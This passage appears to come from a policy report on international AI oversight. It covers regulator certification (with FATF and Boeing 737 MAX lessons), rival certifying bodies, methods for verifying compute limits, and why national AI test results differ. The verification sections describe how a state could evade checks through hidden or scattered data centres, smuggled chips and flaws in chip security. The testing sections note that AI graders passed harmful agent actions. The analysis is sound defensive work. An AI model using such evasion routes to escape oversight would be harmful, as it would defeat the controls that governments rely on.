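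Evidence of political bias in the FATF's grey-listing is mixed. India's foreign minister told party colleagues in 2021 that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts, but reviewers had also documented real failings in Pakistan. The FATF's 2016 review of the United States found that it did not comply at all with the recommendation on identifying the true owners of companies, yet the country stayed off the list. That wasn't necessarily favouritism, since American investigators got good results in other areas and the FATF has listed other members, such as Turkey and South Africa.

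The American case also shows that a rating can soon go out of date. Congress passed a law on company ownership, and the FATF raised the US rating in March 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting rules.

### When the best-regarded regulator failed

Boeing's 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

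The FAA relied heavily on Boeing when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. American law let the agency delegate checks to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf but were paid by Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had eventually delegated about 90% of the plane's certification plans. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents with such duties reported possible undue pressure.

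Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful during development. An international panel that included Chinese and European officials concluded in 2019 that separate groups at the FAA had received information about the software in fragments, so few people there could see the whole risk. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots tried to counter the software, but the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to a similar malfunction, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after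 taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

China's aviation authority grounded the country's 96 MAX planes the next day, pointing to similarities between the crashes. The same day, the FAA said the plane was airworthy. The EU and Britain grounded it on 12 March, and the United States did so on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. China's decision was right on the evidence then available, and almost everyone else followed within two days, though people could question its motives because it was in a trade dispute with the United States.

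Under an EU agreement with the United States, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, relied heavily on the FAA's checks of American planes. But EASA refused to rely on the FAA's assessment of the repairs to the MAX. It examined the new software itself, looked at parts of the design beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly on 18 November 2020. EASA cleared it ten weeks later and added conditions, including a procedure that let pilots silence a distracting false alarm. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023.

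These authorities stopped relying on American certification for one type of plane, but they kept accepting American certificates for others, and none of them left ICAO or cancelled its agreements with the United States. They could do this because they had engineers who could judge the repairs. A country that relied on a foreign AI regulator would likewise need some testers of its own. It also helped that the authorities could keep the plane from flying, whereas people who have already downloaded an AI model can keep using it.

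ICAO's audits had given little warning. The United States scored about 90% after its 2007 audit, well above the world average. Auditors checked whether the country had the laws, procedures and qualified staff to certify planes, and it did. They didn't check Boeing's design, and their general questions were unlikely to reveal that delegation had gone too far in one project ten years later. An audit of AI regulators could fail in the same way if developers still ran most of the tests, as they do in many places. To guard against this, auditors could pick a few recent models at random and follow each through the regulator's files, from the developer's first disclosure to the final decision.

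### What the EU lets foreign assessors do

The EU's AI Act already allows limited reliance on foreign assessors. Some "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices, need an independent assessment before they go on sale. Under Article 39, a body outside the EU may do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the same requirements as a European one, or equivalent requirements. For instance, it can't have designed the system or advised the company that sells it.

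No such agreement seems to exist yet. The EU has older recognition agreements with the United States, Japan and several other countries, but they cover listed products such as radio equipment. An agreement is also less urgent than it was. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, moving the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

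Article 39 wouldn't let the EU rely on a foreign regulator for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises those itself. It also concerns the independence of testing companies, while an international certifier would have to judge the independence of a state body. It could still give European officials practice assessing foreign testers on products where a mistake would do less harm.

### Whose verdict would countries accept?

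A UN body would have the broadest support. All 193 member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, along with companies and researchers. But Tanner and colleagues report that the UN has authorised only one more session. A separate scientific panel has a three-year mandate, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. Refusing to certify a country's regulator would be far more political. The United States sent only a working-level official to Geneva, so it would be unlikely to let the UN decide who may trade in AI.

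Trager and colleagues had already doubted that the UN was the right place, because the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They suggested a private non-profit or a partnership between governments and others instead, perhaps with board seats for whichever countries lead in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar rule for leaders in nuclear technology.

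Any organization that hosted the certifying body would have trouble enforcing audits on the two leading AI countries, the United States and China. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 biggest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If either refused an audit, the other members could not deprive it of much AI. They could close their markets to it or withhold chip-making equipment, which a few of them control, but at a high cost to themselves.

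The International Network has more technical skill than the UN. Its ten members, including the United States, the EU and the UK, regularly test AI models. China is not a member and would have little reason to accept a verdict from a group that excludes it. The members are also the bodies that most need auditing, so the network would be certifying its own members. It would be better suited to reviews in which members study each other's methods. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues for this sort of federated network over central control. It also recommends continually mapping what institutions can do, with less emphasis on ranking countries.

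China has its own candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records later signatures by Iran, Vietnam and others. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who said the organisation had 38 founding members and would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries.

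So far the organisation doesn't look like a certifier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes broad aims of cooperation and safe development but doesn't mention audits. A summary by the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's functions, and those standards could later become a basis for audits. But because the organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and owes its existence to China, many outsiders wouldn't believe it could fail a Chinese regulator until it had done so.

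The China Media Project argued before the signing that Beijing would put national strategy ahead of safety. Its researchers easily got two Chinese models to explain how to make anthrax and explosives. Those tests are evidence of weak safeguards in two 2025 models, but little evidence of how an international secretariat would behave. The stronger objection is that the Chinese government treats open models as a national strategy, so an organisation it leads might hesitate to say that publishing a model's weights was too dangerous.

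The United States would probably reject the organisation's verdicts whatever their quality. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of a US statement on AI. Under the draft, countries that joined China's framework would lose their place in a US-led coalition. Kazakhstan had already joined both. Much like the 2023 proposal, this would make market access conditional, but on political loyalty rather than on how well a country oversees AI.

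The UK's AI Security Institute is a possible compromise, but it could hardly fail an American regulator, because the White House has interrupted its access to new models. The institute has tested more than 30 frontier models and publishes its testing software. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes the case for the institute and describes "very robust" relations with Washington, but it predates the interruption. Its author also holds a fellowship named after Google, whose models the institute tests. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, could imagine it sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps build a biological weapon, but he doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

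No certifying body would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Aviation partly avoids this problem because ICAO publishes findings and leaves each government to decide how to respond. Auditors from several political blocs could likewise publish facts about each AI regulator without passing or failing it. Governments would have less reason to block such audits, though the published facts could still embarrass them.

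### Signs of independence that an auditor could check

Auditors can look for conditions that make it possible for a regulator to defy its government, and for signs that it has done so, but nobody can directly measure whether it would.

| What to examine | Evidence to ask for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who sets the budget, for how many years, and whether developers contribute | A secure budget may still be too small |
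| Dismissal | Who can remove the leaders, on what grounds, and how many left early | A loyal leader never needs removing |
| Publication | Whether ministers or developers can delay or edit findings | Staff may censor themselves |
| Power to compel | The law, and how often the regulator has used it | A government may discourage its use |
| Outside interests | Staff shareholdings, past employers and later jobs | Favours may leave no record |
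| Other duties | Whether the same body promotes industry or negotiates trade | Pressure may come from another ministry |
| Record | Criticism of domestic and foreign developers | Domestic models may really be safer |

Research on central banks shows why auditors should look beyond a regulator's legal protections. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries. In rich countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but frequent changes of central bank governor went with higher inflation. Laws protecting governors had little effect where politicians ignored them. The American privacy oversight board would also have looked independent on paper the year before it lost most of its members.

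Auditors also shouldn't average the results. A high score on one sign does not make up for a low score on another, because a government or company that wants to influence a regulator will use whichever weakness it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, would score fairly well on publication but badly on power to compel, while the EU's AI Office would score well on power to compel but badly on other duties.

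Most of these signs can change in a day, while audits may be years apart. A certifier could require a regulator to report at once if its leader was dismissed, its budget was cut or a publication was blocked. Other countries would then know to do their own checks on the next model that regulator approved.

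## What can be checked about AI without trusting the other country's regulator?

A government that wants to check a foreign developer itself needs a definite claim to check. For example, inspectors might be able to confirm that no training run above a set size took place without the agreed tests. They could not confirm that a company "develops its models safely", because two honest inspectors might disagree about what that means.

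### From a promise to a checkable claim

To make that claim precise, governments would have to agree how to measure a training run, which tests count, and whether further training of an old model starts a new run. If they set the limit at 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, a run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours on leading 2023 chips, or 10,000 chips running for a month.

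Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking such a rule into four parts. In this case, inspectors would have to establish that:

1. the developer really did the training it declared, with the code and data it declared
2. every declared run above the limit had the agreed tests
3. the declared data centres did no other big runs
4. nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, big enough for a forbidden run

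A country that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so the scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, they have about a 20% chance of catching a country that cheats carefully.

Narrower claims are easier to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives several examples, including the claim that the model running on certain chips is the same one that passed certain tests. A developer could support that claim with evidence from a single data centre, because the claim doesn't cover what happened elsewhere. Verifying that nobody did any forbidden training requires all four checks.

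Even if inspectors can check a claim perfectly, the claim may not cover the danger. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations or on a test score may not capture the harm governments want to prevent.

The other country's regulator could still collect its companies' declarations, much as national authorities do for nuclear material, but foreign governments would treat those declarations as claims to test. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to test them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Other researchers' methods fit roughly into these categories. In the first, people can examine records, sites and staff. In the second, mathematics or repeated computation can confirm what a computer did. In the third, equipment in a data centre can monitor or restrict its chips.

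### Records, inspectors and witnesses

Oversight starts when a company declares where its chips are, how many hours they ran and what they did. Inspectors can then look for missing hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the company can account for 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million are too few for a forbidden run that needs 7 million, so inspectors don't need to find out how they were used. But five such data centres would have 8 million unexplained chip-hours in total, which would be enough for the run if the centres could work together.

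*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log the chips and hours each job used, who started it and, depending on the type of job, the model or data involved. The company might publish a summary every two weeks showing how much computing went to customers, to research that makes models more capable, and to other work. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research, and an outside auditor would check the summary.

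Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they estimate that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check a promise to move most computing away from capability research, but not to rule out a single forbidden run at a big company. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% of 90 days' computing is 13 million chip-hours, nearly twice what the run in the example needs.

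A rival could also learn a great deal about a company's plans from the full logs, so a foreign government would probably see only the summary and have to trust the auditor. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's advisers, points out that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

Inspectors could start work almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that no chips can be removed unnoticed. The inspecting country would need to trust only its own people and equipment, but the host would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

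*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists some less intrusive methods for enforcing American export controls. Video inspections of data centres are relatively established and are intrusive mainly during setup. Officials can also compare a customer's stated use of chips with its line of business, which isn't intrusive. Auditing how much computing a cloud company rents to each customer would be newer and more intrusive. According to the paper, export enforcement would be a chance to test such methods before an international agreement depended on them.

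Even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns almost nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Satellites and energy data have the same limitation, though a government can use them without permission. A leading 2023 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them could need 70 megawatts before cooling. Infrared images may show the heat the site gives off.

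Many employees of an AI developer know what it computes on a big project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. An agreement could let employees see some of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognise a false one. It could also let them meet foreign inspectors regularly in person. Rewards and anonymous reporting might encourage them to speak up. Inspectors could also interview staff who had not volunteered anything and look for inconsistencies in their answers. To protect company secrets, both sides would agree in advance on a narrow list of subjects to discuss.

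Witnesses are the cheapest source of evidence about what happens inside a laboratory, and using them requires no new technology. But nobody knows how well this would work, because a government could restrict a forbidden project to a small group of loyal people. An engineer might also fear prosecution for passing state secrets to foreigners, so a promise of protection would mean little unless domestic law backed it. Baker and colleagues add that AI may do more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal a violation. Even then, data centres would probably need people to build, maintain and manage them.

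### What random inspections can catch

Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, five of them are breaking an agreement, and inspectors visit 20 that they choose at random. For *N* declared sites, *b* sites in breach and *n* inspections, the chance of visiting at least one offender is:

1 − C(*N* − *b*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*, and the fraction is the share of possible choices that miss every site in breach. If 5 of 100 sites are in breach and inspectors visit 20 at random, the fraction is C(95, 20) / C(100, 20), or about 32%. The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one site in breach.

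If inspectors drew a new random sample of 20 sites the next year and the same five were still in breach, their chance of finding at least one over the two years would be about 90%. To reach 95% in one round, they would have to visit 45 sites. If only one of the 100 sites were in breach, 20 visits would have a 20% chance of finding it. This is a serious weakness for an AI agreement, because one forbidden training run might be all a country needs, whereas it gains little from a few extra warheads.

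The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit the site. If they recognised it only half the time, their chance of catching at least one of the five offenders would fall from 68% to 41%. Better tools inside the data centre could therefore improve detection as much as more inspectors would.

The formula also covers only declared sites. If a country does its forbidden training at a data centre it never declared, random inspections can't select that site, even if they cover all 100 declared ones. A long run of clean inspections is therefore no evidence that hidden sites don't exist. Some countries might move their violations to undeclared sites because inspections of declared ones work well.

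### Proof that a computation took place

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, along with the code and data used between one copy and the next. The inspectors pick one of these copies at random and continue training it with the same code and data. If the developer's records are accurate, the result should closely match the next saved copy.

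Repeating 1% of the 7-million-chip-hour run would take about a month on 100 chips. Inspectors would need to report only whether the copies match. But a developer won't hand its model and data to a rival government to run the test, and the inspectors can't rely on results from the developer's own computers.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both countries secure. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers, while the other country would control the building's communications and check everyone who left. The centre would take in the model and release only a short answer. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Researchers also need better tests to detect records of training that never took place. Amodo is building a pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia chips.

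Another method uses security features inside the chips. According to Lawfare, one country runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data, although it sees only the result.

In confidential computing, both sides first examine a program. Each then encrypts its own data so that only this program, running on particular hardware, can read it. The chip runs the program and attaches a digital signature to the answer. An inspector could find out whether a model passed a test without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, but this wouldn't establish whether the test was any good.

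Nvidia already includes this technology in some of its chips. The Oxford Martin initiative says the technology can support checks on less sensitive computations today, at a limited scale. In a pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute used such features to test an Anthropic model confidentially.

The weakness is that both countries have to trust the chip. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, according to Baker and colleagues, and a foreign intelligence service would have far more money and time. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after making the chip, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

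The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also wants the developer and at least one other party to hold records of what AI systems did, in a form that would show any tampering.

Inspectors can check that a developer did what it declared by repeating the computation or confirming it cryptographically. These methods don't rule out undeclared computations, so inspectors also need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

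### Devices in the data centre

Chips that train a big model together exchange data constantly. A network tap copies some of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the traffic the declared work should produce. A tap that captured everything passing between the chips would give the strongest evidence, but engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips. A tap further away is easier to install but captures less of the traffic.

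*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The method produces raw evidence for later checks without requiring both countries to trust the same processor. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has a similar aim and combines taps with other controls on the movement of information.

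Simpler sensors could measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If chips use more power than their declared job requires, or the job takes suspiciously long, they may be doing something else as well. These readings expose less of a company's work than its network traffic would, but they are less precise. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could make it hard to identify a chip's work from its power use alone.

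The host country would worry about what else the devices recorded. It could limit how much information they sent out, or keep them off the internet and let inspectors collect the readings in person. The inspecting country would worry that the host had tampered with the devices, so it would put them in cases that showed any tampering and examine a random sample. Close monitoring might take a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave a bigger margin of error.

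Some equipment could restrict chips instead of monitoring them. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a narrow link to the outside. That link could carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would need to examine the wiring but not the code. This approach would suit a data centre whose owner had promised to use it only for running models.

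Chips could also report roughly where they are by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it, so this works only if nobody can extract the key.

A more ambitious device would be a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it could connect to. Its case might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They did not predict that anyone would do this work, and two years later the projects that Amodo describes are still pilots and experiments.

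### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group similar methods into six layers, three that depend on technology and three that depend on people. If fully developed, each layer could do all four parts of the job on its own.

| Layer | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Secure designs that outsiders have examined, and chipmakers willing to use them |
| Network taps | Suitable taps, and a way to show that the traffic came only from the declared work |
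| Power meters and other sensors | Good estimates of what declared work should consume, tests for fake records, and tamper-proof cases |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels and legal protection |
| Interviews with staff | Access to staff, and agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Little that is new, though other countries may be unable to check its findings |

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a particular violation, and the layers work independently. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so together they have an 88% chance of catching it. If one layer fails completely, the other five still have an 83% chance.

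A scheme gets this benefit only if its layers cover the same part of the job. Five ways to check declared data centres, for example, provide no protection against a hidden one. The layers also share some weaknesses. Taps and sensors are both likely to need separate trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so a flaw in those computers could undermine two layers at once.

The layers of verification that depend on people help protect the others. To defeat a chip's security features, a government might need engineers to find or create a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could tell an inspector.

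Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also say that most methods need years of research, though they think closer physical access could often make up for missing technology.

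An agreement signed now would therefore have to be crude. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. A shutdown is easy to verify because an idle data centre uses little power, but it would deprive customers of services that nobody considers dangerous.

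Interest in the technology is growing. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that two months earlier, over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

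Almost none of these methods have been tested against a serious attacker. The start-up Lucid Computing is trying to change that with a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures. Amodo's description of this work comes from people in the business, but a published record of failures would give both governments more reliable evidence than a developer's assurances.

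### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A country could avoid most of these checks by building a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track chips rather than search for buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and follow them to the data centres. Tracking chips would also help inspectors detect training spread over many small sites. A training run that needs 10,000 chips could, in principle, use 100 sites with 100 chips each. The chips at each site would draw only about 70 kilowatts, too little for the site to stand out from the air.

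Harack and colleagues also plan for such scattered training and would extend the rules and checks to small data centres. That might work, but it would be much more expensive and intrusive than watching a few dozen giant ones.

Tracking chips is the better way to find hidden data centres, but it depends on starting early. Companies have already sold millions of chips, and inspectors would have to find many of them. They would also need access to every country's chip factories, including China's. Smuggling networks that already evade export controls could also supply hidden data centres.

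Better algorithms create a problem more gradually. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 7 million chip-hours would take fewer than 900,000. In the earlier example, inspectors could safely ignore 1.6 million unexplained hours at one data centre. Three years later, those hours would be enough for almost two such models.

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties, and think governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that progress will be rapid and intend their proposals to work anyway, since developers will still need specialised chips. But lowering the size limit for monitoring would bring in more sites and require more precise checks.

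Baker and colleagues make a more modest and more plausible claim. They think verification could cover the most advanced models of the day, giving governments time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the models' abilities spread. They don't think limits on computing can keep an ability out of reach forever. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip manufacturing or large experiments on new algorithms, at a high cost.

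### Stolen secrets and suspect devices

Inspections could help a rival steal the model weights or methods that an agreement was meant to control. Harack and colleagues consider the hardest case, a treaty that also covers secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. They propose putting simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and analysing private data in a centre that both sides have verified. The inspecting country would learn whether the other had complied, and as little else as possible.

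That should be much safer than letting foreign experts read a company's code. But a centre that handled both countries' most advanced models would be a target for capable spy services, and one successful theft could end the agreement. Harack and colleagues also accept that some activities may remain impossible to verify, and they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of effort.

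Scher and Thiergart suggest that access for inspectors can replace technology. This would make an early agreement possible, but the inspectors would see more than they would with better tools. A government might accept that for counting chips but refuse it for anything involving a model's code. Limits on the connections between chips are attractive partly because inspectors can check them without seeing any code.

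Even if a device is well designed, a country may suspect that the rival that made it has built in a way to spy on its data centres or shut them down. China's warning about Anthropic's programming tool in July 2026 showed how quickly unexplained functions in foreign software can lead to a security dispute. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so a scheme that relied on those chips' built-in security would require China to trust American hardware. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

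Scher and Thiergart concede that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Separate devices are easier to trust because they can be simpler than an AI chip and designed for security instead of speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that all countries use the same published design, and that each examine how the devices are made and take apart a random sample of the finished ones. As with data centres, a random sample is likely to reveal a fault that affects many devices but likely to miss one that affects a single device.

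The two sides could also develop the devices together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification research well suited to joint work (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025), and Shih and colleagues discuss how to make the research trustworthy to both countries. Engineers from both countries would know why each part was there, and either team could object to a part it didn't understand. They could start with dummy models and ordinary chips, long before either government had to decide whether to allow a device near a real model.

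## Can countries accept one another's AI test results?

Two governments can prove that a test took place and still disagree about the result. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean officials gave one AI model the same school maths problems, and the model's first scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%. All three countries wanted to learn how to test together and had no reason to cheat.

### Why one model gets different scores

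A test score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers many of these choices, and the Network's joint tests have revealed others.

- **Prompts.** A tester can ask a question plainly, or show the model worked examples and tell it to reason step by step.
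- **Tools and limits.** An agent may do better with more software to use, or with permission to write more before it has to stop.
- **Attempts.** A model that solves a hacking task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. One laboratory could honestly report 20% and another 89%.
- **Language.** Safeguards that work in English may fail in Telugu, and a bad translation can spoil the question.
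- **Grading.** Testers often use a second AI model to mark the answers, and its marks depend on its own instructions.
- **Version and access.** Companies that host the same model may compress it or let it read less text at once. Safeguards may be on or off.

Two laboratories could follow the guide carefully and still get different scores. The guide recommends grading all answers the same way, but lets testers adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most that the model can do. A laboratory that is better at writing prompts will then get higher scores from the same model.

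### What the joint exercises found

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint exercises. The models tested are now old, so the results matter mainly for what they show about testing.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
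| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other members | Gave advice | All took part | All but the US took part |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Several, mostly unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |
| Main disagreement | Up to 9.4 points between laboratories | Up to 18.9% of cases between human and AI graders | 23% and 28% of cases, on average, between humans and two AI graders |

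The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) found that the maths scores differed because the laboratories set different limits on how much the model could write and used different software to extract its final answer. After the teams shared their code and records, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

A gap on a reading test came instead from how each country instructed the model. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. They got a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, which both used basic instructions. The three countries had in effect measured different things, so there was no mistake to correct.

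In February 2025 the members agreed on the prompts for their hacking tests in advance, which saved time later. The main remaining difficulty was grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

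The human reviewers were an imperfect standard too. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same question again. Local law also affected their judgments. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so Canadian reviewers no longer considered the request a misuse.

Grading became harder in July 2025, when the members tested agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with humans of about 23% for one AI grader and 28% for the other. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Both AI graders classed the request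 as harmless. The graders also disagreed with humans about agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

Faults in a test can make a model look less capable than it is. In the hacking tests of July 2025, agents ran into bugs in their virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. Some other choices about how to run the tests made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, for example, led to almost no more successes.

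### The same test in Singapore and South Korea

A later experiment by two members is the best evidence on whether a second laboratory would reach the same conclusion. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 12 office tasks, such as writing a welcome email without revealing the passwords in an employee's files. The Singaporean and Korean institutes used the same models, tasks, marking criteria and AI grader, but each built its own test environment.

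On the six tasks Singapore designed, the best agent did everything correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs (58%) in Singapore and 21 of 60 (35%) in South Korea. Chance alone would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. The agents' ranking also differed between the two countries. On the six Korean tasks, Model B met the most criteria for correct work in Singapore's runs, while Model A met the most in South Korea's.

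But the two institutes agreed closely on whether Model B handled data safely. It did so in all 60 of Singapore's runs of its own tasks, and in 59 of South Korea's 60. They differed mostly on whether the agent finished the job correctly. A foreign government could reasonably have relied on either institute's finding that the agent was careful with data in those tasks, but not on either's estimate of its competence.

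An agent can also seem safe because it fails before it has a chance to do harm. In South Korea's runs of the Korean tasks, Model C never reached the relevant step for 19.1% of the safety criteria, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's runs. The researchers reported these cases separately so they would not count as good behaviour.

The Network's own exercises involved less independent checking than a list of ten members suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of what each member did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and Canada translated and graded, but there is no record of either running a model. Australia, France, South Korea, Japan and the EU's AI Office did run some tests of their own. A member that only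 grades the answers can catch a marking error but may not notice that the model was set up badly.

### Agreement on methods but not on results

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator.

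In February 2026, the members published a list of points they agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not settled what testers should keep secret, what to prioritize when money is short, or how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it.

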